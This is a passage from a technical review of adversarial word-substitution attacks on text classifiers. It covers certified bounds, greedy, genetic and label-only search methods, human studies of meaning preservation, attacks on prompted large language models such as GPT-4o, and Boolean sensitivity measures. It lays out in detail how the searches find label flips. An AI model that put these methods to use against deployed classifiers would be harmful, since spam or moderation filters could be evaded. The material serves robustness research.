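# Sensitivity and adversarial robustness of text classifiers under word substitution

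## What has to be judged: a classifier, its allowed substitutions and its worst case

A text classifier assigns a piece of writing to one of a fixed set of categories. A spam filter sorts mail into wanted and unwanted, a sentiment classifier marks a film review as positive or negative, and a topic classifier files a news story under sport or business. Modern classifiers learn from labelled examples, and even small ones correctly label nearly nine in ten film reviews in a standard collection.

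The same classifiers can change their output when someone swaps a word or two for near-synonyms. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) describes a review containing the words "I've finally found a movie worse than", which the paper's classifier labelled negative. Replacing "found" with "discovered" changed the label to positive, though the review was still clearly negative. A classifier is robust to such swaps if its label stays correct even when someone chooses the swaps to cause an error. Sensitivity is a looser idea, meaning how readily the output changes when a word changes. Much of the work in this field concerns what one of these properties implies about the other.

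Goyal, Doddapaneni and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP*, sort attacks on text into edits of characters, words and whole sentences. Word substitutions are harder to notice than character edits, many of which a spell-checker catches. They are also easier to control than sentence paraphrases, which often change the meaning slightly. Word substitutions suit mathematical analysis too, because each position in the text has a finite list of possible replacements.

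Most of this research concerns small, specialised classifiers, which remain in use because they cost less. Valdes Gonzalez (2026), in *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification*, compared them with two prompted large language models, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on four standard benchmarks. The small models did as well or better, at a tenth to a hundredth of the cost and delay. Stronger language models have appeared since, so the accuracy result may be out of date, but the difference in cost matters more to anyone classifying millions of texts a day. Switching to large models would not remove the problem either, since *S-GBT* (Bouri, Erradi and Saoud, 2026) cites recent evidence that altered inputs can also mislead large models used as classifiers.

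### From words to a label

A classifier turns a text into a label in three steps. It first looks up each word's embedding, a vector of typically a few hundred numbers, in a table. Words used in similar ways usually have embeddings that lie close together. A neural network then combines the embeddings into one score per class, called a logit. Finally, the classifier predicts the class with the highest score.

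Classifiers differ mainly in the middle step. The simplest design, a bag of words, averages or adds up the embeddings and ignores word order. A convolutional network (CNN) slides small filters along the text, each combining a few neighbouring words at a time, and then pools the results. An LSTM (long short-term memory network) processes the words in order and updates a running summary, with learned gates that set how much of the old summary to keep and how much of the new word to add. In each of its many layers, a transformer recomputes each word's vector as a weighted mixture of the vectors of all the words in the text, with weights that depend on the words. BERT, the transformer that appears most often in this literature, first learns to fill in hidden words in a large body of text and then trains on labelled examples of the task. *Advances in Pre-trained Language Models for Domain-Specific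 Text Classification* (2025), a systematic review, describes this two-stage training as standard.

How close the classifier is to changing its label shows in the margin, the score of the predicted class minus the score of the next best class. Write $s_k(x)$ for the score of class $k$ on text $x$, and $c$ for the class predicted on the original text. The margin is then

$$m(x) = s_c(x) - \max_{k \neq c} s_k(x).$$

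When an attacker alters the text, $c$ stays fixed at the original prediction while the scores change. The prediction flips when $m$ falls below zero.

A toy classifier will illustrate the later methods. It scores film reviews by adding up one weight per word, so each embedding is a single number. "Funny" has weight 1.0, "warm" 0.8, and the other words of the review "a funny, warm film" have weight 0. The classifier adds a constant of −0.9 and predicts "positive" if the total exceeds 0. This review scores 1.0 + 0.8 − 0.9 = 0.9. The score of "negative" is fixed at 0, so the margin is also 0.9.

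### Allowed substitutions and adversarial examples

An attacker who could write anything would simply replace a good review with a bad one, and a classifier that changed its label would be right to do so. The question only makes sense once somebody has fixed what the attacker may do. The usual device is a list for each position in the text. Jia and colleagues write $S(x,i)$ for the words that may stand at position $i$ of text $x$, the original word included. The attacker picks one word from each list, independently, and can therefore reach exactly the texts

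$$A(x) = \{x' : x'_i \in S(x,i) \text{ for every position } i\}.$$

The lists of allowed substitutions normally come from an automatic measure of similarity in meaning, often with a cap of eight substitutes per word. Jia and colleagues compute the lists once, from the original text, which at least makes the set of reachable texts well defined. An earlier attack recomputed them after each change, so one swap could permit or forbid another, and a word could drift from its original meaning in several small steps.

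In the toy example the attacker may change "funny" to "amusing" (weight 0.5), "warm" to "tepid" (0.2) and "film" to "movie" (−0.1). Two choices at each of three positions give eight texts. (The article becomes "an" where grammar requires it, and has weight 0 either way.)

| Text | Sum of word weights | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| a funny, warm film | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| a funny, warm movie | 1.7 | 0.8 |
| an amusing, warm film | 1.3 | 0.4 |
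| a funny, tepid film | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| an amusing, warm movie | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| a funny, tepid movie | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| an amusing, tepid film | 0.7 | −0.2 |
| an amusing, tepid movie | 0.6 | −0.3 |

No single swap flips the label, but "amusing" and "tepid" together do. In this classifier the effects of separate swaps add up. The first reduces the margin by 0.5 and the second by 0.6, for a total of 1.1, which exceeds the original margin of 0.9. In a real network the effect of one swap generally depends on the other words, so the result of a combination can't be worked out from the effects of its individual swaps.

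An adversarial example is a text reached by allowed substitutions that the classifier mislabels although the true label is unchanged. In *Quantifying Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2022) count as adversarial every reachable text whose predicted label differs from the original's true label, and most other researchers do the same in practice. This is correct only if the allowed substitutions never change what the text means, and they easily can. For example, "tepid" is a reasonable substitute for "warm" in a description of bathwater, but a reviewer who calls a film tepid is complaining. Human readers have to judge whether "an amusing, tepid film" is still a positive review, and if they decide that it is not, the classifier's new label is not an error.

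A useful classifier has to distinguish some words that are linked by a short chain of near-synonyms. Giving near-synonyms identical embeddings would stop any swap from having an effect, but it would also merge these words. If word A is a neighbour of B, and B of C, all three must share one vector, and so must any further neighbours. Jia and colleagues considered this rule and found that, in their vocabulary of 50,000 words, it would have merged 19,122 words into one group, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

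### The worst case and the average case

A correctly classified text $x$ is robust if the classifier gives the correct label to every text in $A(x)$, or equivalently, if the smallest margin over $A(x)$ is above zero. Robust accuracy is the share of test texts that are robust. Clean accuracy is the share of test texts classified correctly without any alteration. Robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy because $A(x)$ always includes the original text.

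The standard is strict, because one combination of swaps that changes the label is enough for a text to fail. In the toy example, six of the eight texts keep the positive label and the average margin is 0.3, but the smallest margin is −0.3. Someone who tried swaps at random would probably think the classifier robust, even though a deliberate search for a label change would find one.

Yang and colleagues found the same split between attacks and random substitutions in a full-sized model. On IMDB, a common test set of film reviews, their attack flipped BERT's label on more than 89.7% of the reviews it tried, changing 4.5 words on average. Yet for more than 90% of the texts, a random choice of allowed substitutions left the label correct with a probability above 0.9. Which figure matters depends on where the changes come from. The attack figure matters when a spammer has time to experiment,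 while ordinary variation in how people write is closer to the random draw.

### Why nobody can check every case

Robust accuracy is exactly defined and could in principle be measured by running the classifier on every reachable text, but the number of texts grows exponentially with the number of positions, because it is the product of the lengths of the lists. Ten positions with nine options each, the original word and eight substitutes, already give $9^{10}$, or about 3.5 billion texts. Jia and colleagues calculate that the median IMDB review has $10^{31}$ reachable versions under their lists, and the worst one $10^{271}$. At a billion texts per second, the median review would take about 300 trillion years.

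Capping the number of changed words greatly reduces the number of texts to check. With at most two changes, the ten-position example shrinks from 3.5 billion texts to 2,961. Yang and colleagues prove that for any fixed cap $r$, the number of texts grows only as a polynomial in the length of the text, roughly as $(nv)^r$ for $n$ words with lists of length $v$. A complete check is therefore feasible for short texts and small caps, but it soon stops being feasible as either grows. A 200-word review with eight substitutes for every word has about 1.3 million versions within two changes and about 670 million within three.

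One run of the classifier is enough to confirm an adversarial example once an attacker has found it, but showing that none exists requires either running the classifier on every text the substitutions allow or giving a mathematical argument that covers them all.

### A ceiling and a floor

Researchers therefore approach robust accuracy from two sides. An attack searches $A(x)$ for a text that flips the label. The share of test texts still classified correctly after the attack, called the accuracy under attack, is an upper bound on robust accuracy, because the search may miss substitutions that flip the label. For example, an attack that tried only single swaps on the toy classifier would miss the flip, and the review would be wrongly counted as safe.

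A certificate is a proof that no allowed substitution changes the prediction on a given text. Such proofs usually replace $A(x)$ with something larger and easier to handle, and show that the label holds even there. Certified accuracy, the share of test texts both classified correctly and certified, is a floor. Every certified text is robust within its lists, but a failed proof may mean only that the larger set took in combinations no attacker can reach. Together:

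$$\text{certified} \;\le\; \text{robust} \;\le\; \text{under attack} \;\le\; \text{clean}.$$

Accuracy under attack can be much higher than true robust accuracy. *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (Huang, Stanforth and colleagues, 2019) reports both, since it used single sentences with at most three edits, few enough to check every case. The model tested had trained on adversarial examples from HotFlip, an attack that uses the network's gradients to choose its edits. For synonym swaps, where no sentence had more than 5,136 versions, accuracy was 76.8% under the HotFlip attack and 74.6% when every version was checked. For typing errors, where a sentence could have 1.4 million versions, the two figures were 74.9% and 25.8%. Part of this larger gap probably arose because the model had trained against the same attack used to test it. But a model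 with ordinary training also had a large gap, with 36.5% accuracy under attack and 10.3% under the complete check.

The word-level result is reassuring only for sets of that size. One of the flips HotFlip missed came from replacing only "provides" with "gives" in a sentence about the kind of romp Hollywood too rarely provides.

Full-length reviews cannot be checked this way, so only the two bounds are available. Jia and colleagues measured both on 1,000 IMDB reviews for the same CNN after three kinds of training. Data augmentation adds texts with random word substitutions to the training set. Robust training trains the network to do well on the certificate itself.

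| Training of the CNN | Accuracy under attack (ceiling) | Certified accuracy (floor) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 7.9% | 0.1% | 7.8 points |
| Data augmentation | 35.2% | 0.3% | 34.9 points |
| Robust | 75.0% | 74.2% | 0.8 points |

In the first row, robust accuracy is poor, at 7.9% at most. In the second, augmentation seems to have helped, but the only evidence is the higher upper bound, and the true figure could be anywhere from 0.3% to 35.2%. A stronger attack might lower the upper bound, or a sharper proof might raise the lower one. Robust training narrows the range to within a point, but clean accuracy fell from 89% to 81%. The bounds nearly meet because the training made the network easier for the proof method to verify. The same method certified almost nothing on the other two networks, so low certified accuracy by itself is weak evidence that a model is fragile.

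Results for ordinarily trained models were much the same seven years later. In *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) tested small versions of Mamba, a newer design that processes text in order and keeps a fixed-size summary of it. Across three training runs, accuracy on IMDB reviews was between 85% and 88.5% on clean text and between 50.5% and 53.5% under attack. Interval proofs certified none of the reviews under synonym substitution, so the robust accuracy of these models lies between 0% and about 50%. That upper bound doesn't show that Mamba is more robust than the older CNN, whose figure was 7.9%, because the two studies used different substitution lists and search methods, and a weaker search raises the bound just as a better model does.

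## Attacking the classifier: choosing the substitutions and searching for a flip

An attack on a text classifier combines a list of allowed substitutions with a method for searching the texts those substitutions can produce. Researchers have often introduced a new list and a new search method in the same paper, which made it hard to tell whether the list or the search produced a high success rate. The list usually matters more, and much of the disagreement over how fragile classifiers are stems from differences over which words may replace which.

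### Where the substitutes come from

Most substitution lists come from word embeddings. Bouri and Saoud (2025), in *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*, take the *k* words nearest to the original within a fixed distance, and Bouri and colleagues used the same rule in 2026. A common setting is the eight nearest words within a distance of 0.5. This rule automatically produces a short list for any word that has an embedding. But words used in similar ways have similar embeddings, so the list mixes synonyms with opposites such as "good" and "bad". Attackers therefore tend to use counter-fitted embeddings, which pull known synonyms together and push known antonyms apart.

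Substitutes can also come from WordNet, a dictionary database. Its editors sorted English words into sets of synonyms, one set for each sense, so opposites should not appear among them. But many words have few or no synonyms in WordNet, and a word with several senses belongs to several sets, so an attack that ignores context may pick a synonym for the wrong sense.

HowNet, another hand-built database, labels each word sense with sememes, which are meant to be the smallest units of meaning. Two words may replace each other if their sememes match. This usually yields more candidates than WordNet does, because words can share all their sememes without being strict synonyms. For the same reason, a substitution can change the meaning of the text.

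A language model can also suggest substitutes. The attack BAE (BERT-based adversarial examples) hides a word and uses BERT to fill the gap, so the candidates depend on the surrounding sentence. A word can fit the gap but change the sentence's meaning. Both "great" and "terrible" fit "The film was ___", for example, so this kind of attack needs a separate check on meaning.

Many attacks check candidate substitutions, whatever list they come from. TextFooler, probably the best-known attack, takes its candidates from counter-fitted embeddings and requires the new word to be the same part of speech. It also compares vectors of the whole text before and after the change, and rejects the change if they differ too much. These checks don't reliably catch a swap like "warm" to "tepid" in a film review. Both words are adjectives for moderate heat, and changing one word hardly moves the vector of a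 long review.

### Whether the swaps keep the meaning

Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) introduced TextFooler in *Is BERT Really Robust?* and reported that its changes preserved meaning and grammar. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) found otherwise in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*. Earlier studies had asked people how similar the original and altered texts were, but two texts that differ in three words look similar whatever those words are. Morris and colleagues instead asked whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and set 4 as the pass mark. TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28, and those of a genetic attack from 2018 averaged 2.70.

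The grammar was often poor as well. An automatic checker found more errors than in the originals for 50% of TextFooler's texts and 32% of the genetic attack's. People shown a mixture of real and altered sentences could tell which was which 69.2% of the time, against 50% for guessing. In one sentence, TextFooler replaced "riveting" with "baffling", "romantic" with "sappy" and "ride" with "motorbike", and BERT's change from positive to negative looks quite reasonable.

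Morris and colleagues then tightened TextFooler's rules until people agreed, on average, that the meaning survived. The main change raised the minimum cosine similarity between the embeddings of the old and new words from 0.5 to 0.9, where 1 means the vectors point the same way and 0 means they are at right angles. They also raised the minimum similarity of the whole text to 0.98 and rejected any change that added a grammatical error. On IMDB reviews, the average rating for how well the meaning survived rose from 3.41 to 4.06. The attack's success rate against BERT fell from 85.0% to 13.9%.

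In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) had people rate individual word swaps from four attacks on BERT, then used a probabilistic analysis to work out what the ratings implied for whole texts. They concluded that between 96% and 99% of the attacks did not preserve meaning. This high figure is less surprising given that an attack makes many swaps, all of which have to be acceptable. If 70% of swaps were acceptable, independently of one another, a text with ten swaps would keep its meaning only about 3% of the time.

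Whether this excuses the classifiers depends on the standard for an adversarial example, which has to keep its true label but not its whole meaning. A review can lose much of its sense and still be an obvious complaint. *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) describes a review that called a film one of "the dullest movies". TextFooler changed "dullest" to "neatest", a very poor synonym, and the classifier switched to positive. Human raters still gave the altered review 1.0 on a five-point sentiment scale, the most negative score possible, because the rest of it was still damning.

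By this weaker standard the attacks do much better. Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues ran four of them on 170 IMDB reviews against RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, and had other people rate the sentiment of the altered reviews. The classifier had 93.8% accuracy on unaltered text. Of the texts that flipped it, between 82% and 93% kept their original sentiment, depending on the attack. These shares are somewhat inflated because the analysis left out 80 texts whose average rating fell exactly in the middle.

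The length of the text probably explains part of the difference. Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *LBA*, asked ten volunteers to label texts that had fooled BERT, 50 for each of five attacks. The volunteers chose the original label 64% to 91% of the time on IMDB reviews, which average 215 words, and 63% to 70% of the time on MR, a collection of single sentences from film reviews that average 20 words. A long review still has many unaltered words that show the reviewer's opinion, whereas the attack may replace the only such word in a short sentence. The study doesn't report how well the volunteers labelled the unaltered sentences, so some of the errors on MR may be unrelated to the attack.

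### When people write the attack

Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues mainly wanted to test whether people could choose substitutions better than these crude automatic lists. They recruited 43 crowdworkers and gave each four reviews to attack. The workers could replace single words but not add or delete any, and had to keep the meaning and grammar intact. After every change, the screen showed the classifier's new confidence and marked in colour the words that influenced it most. Each worker had to submit at least 15 rounds of changes before moving on to the next review.

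| Attack | Reviews that flipped | Flipped reviews that kept their sentiment | Average queries per valid flip | Reviews with added grammatical errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 48.8% | 58% | 10.9 | 34.7% |
| Genetic | 38.2% | 86% | 3,558 | 37.1% |
| TextFooler | 99.4% | 93% | 515 | 56.5% |
| BAE | 43.0% | 82% | 293 | 92.4% |
| SememePSO | 100% | 82% | 140,956 | 22.4% |

(SememePSO combines HowNet sememes with a particle swarm search. A query is one run of the classifier.)

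The workers flipped the classifier's prediction on about half of the reviews, but independent raters judged that four in ten of those flips also changed the sentiment, which the workers had been told to preserve. The attacks were therefore valid on more than a quarter of the reviews. The same people flipped 86% when they could change words without regard to meaning, so preserving meaning made the task hard. Researchers with experience in the field did even worse than the crowdworkers.

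People needed only about 11 queries for a valid flip, while the most efficient program needed nearly 300. The comparison is a little unfair to the programs, because the count leaves out the queries used to produce the coloured highlighting, and a person could not be asked to try 3,000 versions anyway. Still, a human attacker with a few minutes and access to the classifier is a realistic threat, and limiting the number of queries would do little to stop one.

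The language model's suggestions were the least grammatical of all, which is surprising because the method is meant to produce fluent text. One of BAE's suggestions for "dullest" was "liest". BERT builds rare words from fragments, and "liest" looks like a fragment that the attack used as a whole word.

People also chose different words than TextFooler did. A follow-up study, *Identifying Human Strategies for Generating Word-Level Adversarial Examples* (Mozes, Kleinberg and Griffin, 2022), compared how often the original words and their replacements occurred in the classifier's training data. TextFooler's replacements were about twelve times rarer than the words they replaced, while the human ones were not quite twice as rare. This suggests why automatic attacks succeed so often. Replacing "annoying" with "galling" keeps the meaning for a reader, but the classifier may have seen "galling"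 only a handful of times, so it has had little chance to learn that the word expresses a complaint.

### How greedy search works

Once the list of substitutes is fixed, the attacker has to find a combination that flips the label. Dong, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions*, describe this as a combinatorial problem that researchers believe to be NP-hard, which in practice means that no known method solves every case quickly. Attacks therefore take shortcuts. Most are black-box attacks, which submit texts and look at the output without access to the network's weights.

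The usual shortcut is to rank the positions by importance and work down the ranking. Write $p_y(x)$ for the classifier's score for the correct label $y$, and $x_{-i}$ for the text with word $i$ removed. The importance of word $i$, as *Differential Robustness in Transformer Language Models* (2025) gives it for TextFooler, is

$$I_i = p_y(x) - p_y(x_{-i}).$$

TextFooler starts with the most important word, tries its substitutes, keeps the one that lowers the score most, and moves on to the next word until the label flips. Such searches are called greedy because they make the best choice at each step and never revise earlier ones.

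With the toy classifier from the previous section, removing "funny" from "a funny, warm film" lowers the score by 1.0, removing "warm" lowers it by 0.8, and removing "film" changes nothing. TextFooler would first replace "funny" with "amusing", which lowers the margin from 0.9 to 0.4. Replacing "warm" with "tepid" then lowers it to −0.2, which flips the label.

A 200-word review with eight substitutes per word has $9^{200}$ reachable versions, but the search needs at most 200 queries to rank the words and 1,600 to test the substitutes. Jin and colleagues point out that the number of queries grows only in proportion to the length of the text.

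Removing a word is an imperfect guide to what replacing it will do. "Film" has an importance of zero in the example, yet changing it to "movie" lowers the score by 0.1. PWWS (probability weighted word saliency), another greedy attack from 2019, takes this into account. For each position it finds the substitute that causes the largest drop, $\Delta_i$, and ranks the positions by

$$\text{priority}_i = \operatorname{softmax}(I)_i \cdot \Delta_i,$$

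where softmax turns the importances into positive weights that sum to 1. A position comes early in the order if the word matters and a damaging substitute exists. PWWS then makes the chosen replacements one after another until the label changes. It takes its substitutes from WordNet.

### What greedy search can miss

In the toy classifier, the effects of swaps add up, so a greedy search that picks the most damaging substitute at each position finds the same smallest margin as checking every combination. In real networks the effects need not add up, and greedy search can miss a flip. Suppose a review has a margin of 0.9. Swap A alone raises it to 1.0 and swap B alone raises it to 1.1, but together they lower it to −0.3. A greedy attack tries each swap separately, rejects both because neither lowers the margin, and leaves the review classified correctly. This can happen in an ordinary convolutional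 network because its filters respond to combinations of neighbouring words, so a pair of new words can trigger a response that neither would cause alone.

Greedy search can also commit to a swap too early, because the best first swap may not be part of the best pair. Guo and colleagues describe how each accepted swap leaves fewer combinations to try, since the search never revisits that position.

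Genetic and particle swarm attacks search over combinations of swaps instead. A genetic attack keeps a population of altered versions of the text. In each generation it favours the versions that lower the correct label's score most, combines words from pairs of parents to produce offspring, and occasionally makes an extra random swap. Particle swarm search also keeps many versions at once. Each version changes by copying words from its own best earlier form and from the best version found by any member of the swarm. Both methods can find pairs of swaps that work only together, because a version can keep a swap that doesn't help yet.

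Morris and colleagues measured how much the joint effects matter in practice by giving greedy and genetic search the same substitution rules, on 1,000 MR sentences with BERT as the target. Under TextFooler's own loose rules, greedy search succeeded on 91.1% of sentences and genetic search on 95.0%. Under the strict rules, the figures were 10.6% and 12.0%. In the loose setting, genetic search used an average of 3,226 queries per sentence, more than forty times greedy search's 77. Genetic search therefore raised the success rate by only one to four percentage points, compared with a drop of about eighty points when the rules were tightened.

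Neither search is exhaustive, and the complete checks by Huang and colleagues found flips that an attack had missed. Morris and colleagues' result is therefore good evidence that TextFooler's high success rates came from its rules, but weaker evidence that greedy search finds nearly all the flips that exist.

Many commercial services return only a label, so attackers may also have to work without scores. They then can't compute an importance ranking directly, because removing one word rarely changes the label. Guo and colleagues' attack, LBA, first replaces random words with random synonyms until the label flips, typically changing far more words than necessary. It then proposes one new substitution at a time among the altered positions and accepts or rejects it with a probability that depends on how close the text is to the original, how fluent it is, and how often changes at that position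 have coincided with a flip. As it searches, it also restores original words wherever the label stays flipped. Positions remain open to change throughout the search, so an early choice can't block a later one.

### What attacks find in ordinary classifiers

Early word-substitution attacks removed most of the accuracy of undefended classifiers on IMDB reviews. PWWS cut a convolutional network's accuracy from 89.7% on clean text to 0.6%, and TextFooler cut BERT's from 92.1% to 10.3%. Dong and colleagues measured an LSTM's accuracy at 0.2% under PWWS and 1.0% under a genetic attack.

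These numbers vary between measurements. For their own convolutional network, Dong and colleagues report 7.0% under the genetic attack and 11.3% under PWWS, compared with 0.6% under PWWS in the other measurement. This ten-point difference for the same type of network and the same named attack is most likely due to differences in the training, the word lists or the sampled reviews. Neither search was consistently more effective, since PWWS did more damage to the LSTM while the genetic attack did more to the convolutional network.

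The choice of substitution rules makes a much bigger difference. If an attack on a BERT classifier with 92.1% clean accuracy succeeded as often as the strict version of TextFooler did on IMDB, the classifier's accuracy under attack would be about 79%, not 10%. The 10% figure is closer to the classifier's accuracy against a spammer who doesn't care how the text reads, while the 79% figure is closer to its accuracy on texts that a careful reader would accept as the same review in other words. Even at 79%, the classifier would mislabel many thousands of reviews in a large collection.

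Some papers, including *Differential Robustness in Transformer Language Models*, calculate the success rate as a share of all the test texts, and others as a share of the texts that the classifier originally got right. If an attack lowers accuracy from 78% to 26%, the success rate is 52% by the first method and 67% by the second. Reporting accuracy under attack avoids this ambiguity, because it is 26% in both cases.

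### Large language models as classifiers

A large language model can classify texts without any training on the task. The user supplies an instruction and the text, and a program translates the model's answer into one of the labels. *From Insight to Exploit* (2025) calls this arrangement a zero-shot classifier. Such models resist synonym substitutions better than BERT does, but published attacks still flip many of their answers.

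Guo and colleagues made the most direct comparison, attacking BERT and three language models under the same small budgets of 50 queries for each MR sentence and 200 for each Yelp review. Every attack had access only to the predicted label.

| Classifier | MR: texts flipped | MR: words changed by LBA | Yelp: texts flipped | Yelp: words changed by LBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 91% | 14% | 97% | 8% |
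| Vicuna (7 billion parameters) | 97% | 11% | 75% | 10% |
| LLaMA 2 (7 billion parameters) | 90% | 15% | 63% | 13% |
| GPT-4o | 72% | 20% | 51% | 22% |

GPT-4o was the hardest to fool and needed the most changes. But the paper lists the version as a "mini-tts" model, a name for a small speech variant, so the row may not describe the full GPT-4o.

LBA's success rates come from its first stage, which replaces words at random until the classifier's label changes. Three competing attacks share this stage and have exactly the same rates, but LBA changes fewer words. To fool GPT-4o on MR, the competitors altered about a third of the words in each sentence and LBA about a fifth, which is still a lot for a short sentence. LBA changed fewer words when it attacked BERT on MR, yet volunteers who labelled those sentences chose the original label only 70% of the time. A good part of the 72% success rate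 against GPT-4o may therefore come from sentences whose meaning has changed, and in those cases the model's new label may be right.

*aiXamine* (Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026), a large comparison that covers newer models, includes two collections of ready-made adversarial texts, AdvGLUE and AdvGLUE++. On the sentiment task in AdvGLUE, Gemini 3 answered 85% correctly, Grok 4 79%, GPT-5 72%, Claude 4.5 68% and GPT-4o 66%. On AdvGLUE++ the same models scored between 74% and 86%. General ability doesn't explain the order very well, since Llama 3.3, an older open model with 70 billion parameters, scored 80% on AdvGLUE, ahead of GPT-5.

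These scores are hard to interpret as measures of robustness. The texts are fixed, so nobody searched for the weak points of GPT-5 or Gemini 3 in particular, and a search aimed at any one of these models would probably lower its score further. According to *Decomposed Trust* (2025), the AdvGLUE++ texts came from TextFooler, SememePSO and TextBugger, an attack that also misspells words. AdvGLUE mixes word-level changes with sentence-level ones, according to *aiXamine* (2025), an earlier account of the same test platform. Deniz and colleagues also give no scores for the unaltered texts, so one can't say how many of the errors are due to the alterations.

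Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters averages 56.9% over all the adversarial tasks in the comparison, while a version trained to imitate the outputs of DeepSeek-R1 averages 2.6%. Every task has only two or three possible answers, so random guessing would score far above 2.6%. The imitating model probably failed, at least much of the time, to give its answers in the form the test expected. Deniz and colleagues instead attribute the low score to overconfident predictions that small changes can overturn. Scores on the unaltered texts would have shown which explanation is right.

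Other evidence is mixed. *JevAdvBench* (2026) reports that classic edits to a single text, including synonym swaps, barely affect Jev, a recent model that makes calibrated decisions. *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (2026) tested a language model that marks students' answers and found that synonym swaps reduced its reliability more than typing errors, scanning errors or added words did. The swaps were made automatically, without a search, so the result reflects ordinary variation rather than the worst case. Some swaps also changed the meaning of the answer or broke its grammar, so marking it wrong may have been correct.

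Large models are thus harder than BERT to flip by substitutions, but far from immune. It is difficult to say how much harder, because none of these measurements combines a search aimed at a leading model with human checks on whether the flipped texts kept their labels, and the models change faster than the tests do.

### How a test can mislead

A weak search makes a classifier look more robust than it is. *On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning* (2025) tested one BERT classifier, with 78.0% clean accuracy, against two attacks. Accuracy fell to 58.2% under A2T and to 26.0% under TextFooler. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026) reports a wider spread for a convolutional network with 76.8% clean accuracy, which fell to 44.3% under A2T, 27.6% under BAE and 5.8% under a new genetic attack. The genetic attack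 also changed 21% of the words, compared with about 13% for the others, so some of its advantage came from changing more of the text.

Researchers tend to keep using old attacks because they are convenient. Many rely on TextAttack, a software toolkit with ready-made attacks. *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence* (2025) tests its own method with TextFooler, TextBugger and PWWS, and acknowledges that the toolkit offers little support for newer attacks. A classifier that withstands these three attacks, which date from 2018 and 2019, may still be vulnerable to a later one.

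Allowing an attack too few queries, like using a weak search, makes a classifier look more robust than it is. Guo and colleagues ran TextFooler against the same BERT classifier on MR with different query limits. It flipped 14% of the sentences with 50 queries, 52% with 100, and 73% with 150. On IMDB, the success rate rose from 40% to 75% as the limit increased from 400 to 1,000 queries, and it was still rising at 1,000. A defence that only slows the search can therefore appear to remove the flips unless the tester raises the limit until the success rate stops rising.

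The remaining problem is that the attacker's synonym list may differ from the defender's. A developer who trains a classifier to withstand one list and then attacks it with the same list learns nothing about words outside it. Bouri and Saoud criticise certified defences on this point, because most assume that the defender knows the attacker's list, although real attackers can use any synonym. The mismatch can also work against the defender, because an attack with looser rules will produce flips that the defence was not designed to prevent, including some in texts whose meaning has changed.

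Morris and colleagues tested how much each rule limits their strict attack on BERT by removing the rules separately, keeping the classifier and the search the same. Without the grammar check, the attack's success rate on IMDB rose only slightly, from 13.9% to 15.0%. Without the limit on the similarity of whole texts, it rose to 45.0%. Without the limit on how far a substitute's embedding may lie from the original word's, it rose to 87.1%.

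## Measuring sensitivity: which quantity to compute and what it captures

An attack usually stops once it flips the label, so it shows that a text is vulnerable but not how many other words could have flipped the label. Sensitivity measures quantify how readily the output changes when words change. Researchers have proposed several, which are easy to confuse because they share a name but measure different things. One describes the classification task itself rather than any particular classifier.

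### Counting flips in strings of bits

The idea comes from the theory of Boolean functions, which take a string of $n$ bits and return a single bit. The sensitivity of a function $f$ at a string $x$ is the number of bits that change the output when flipped alone:

$$s(f,x) = |\{\, i : f(x) \neq f(x^{(i)}) \,\}|,$$

where $x^{(i)}$ is $x$ with bit $i$ flipped. The sensitivity of the whole function, $s(f)$, is the largest value at any string.

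Parity returns whether the number of ones is odd. Flipping any bit changes the answer, so its sensitivity is $n$, the highest possible, at every string. The OR function, which returns 1 if at least one bit is 1, also has $s(f) = n$, but it reaches that value only at the string of all zeros. On ten bits, its sensitivity averaged over all 1,024 strings is about 0.02, compared with a maximum of 10.

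The toy classifier from the first section is a Boolean function too, because each of its three positions has two options. It returns "negative" only when the text contains both "amusing" and "tepid". Its sensitivity is 0 at the original review, "a funny, warm film", because no single swap flips the label. Its sensitivity is 2 at "an amusing, tepid film", because undoing either swap restores the positive label. Its average sensitivity over the eight texts is 1.

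A sensitivity of 0 at the original review is misleading, because two swaps together flip the output. Block sensitivity, written $bs(f,x)$, accounts for such combinations. It is the largest number of non-overlapping groups of positions such that changing every position in any one group flips the output. The original review has a block sensitivity of 1, from the group "funny" and "warm". Block sensitivity is never smaller than sensitivity, because a group can be a single position.

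### How far the two counts can differ

*Sensitivity versus block sensitivity of Boolean functions* (Virza, 2010) constructs a family of functions whose smallest interesting member has nine bits, split into three sections of three. The output is 1 if at least one section reads 110 or 001. At the string of all zeros, flipping the last bit of any section produces 001, so the sensitivity is 3. Flipping the first two bits of any section produces 110, which adds three more non-overlapping blocks that change the output, so the block sensitivity is 6. No string has a sensitivity above 3. If the output is 0, each section has at most one bit that would complete a pattern, and if the output is 1 because of a single section, only that section's three bits can change it.

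Larger members of the family satisfy $bs(f) = \tfrac12 s(f)^2 + \tfrac12 s(f)$. Virza found this pattern with a computer search of all functions on up to 12 bits. None had a wider gap, and Virza suggested that this might be the largest gap possible. The next year, *New separation between s(f) and bs(f)* (Ambainis and Sun, 2011) used larger functions to reach $bs(f) = \tfrac23 s(f)^2 - \tfrac13 s(f)$. Its function with a sensitivity of 8 has a block sensitivity of 40, while Virza's formula would give 36.

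Whether the gap could be much larger than quadratic remained open for almost thirty years, and the best proven limit was exponential. Then Hao Huang (2019), in *Induced subgraphs of hypercubes and a proof of the Sensitivity Conjecture*, proved that

$$bs(f) \le s(f)^4$$

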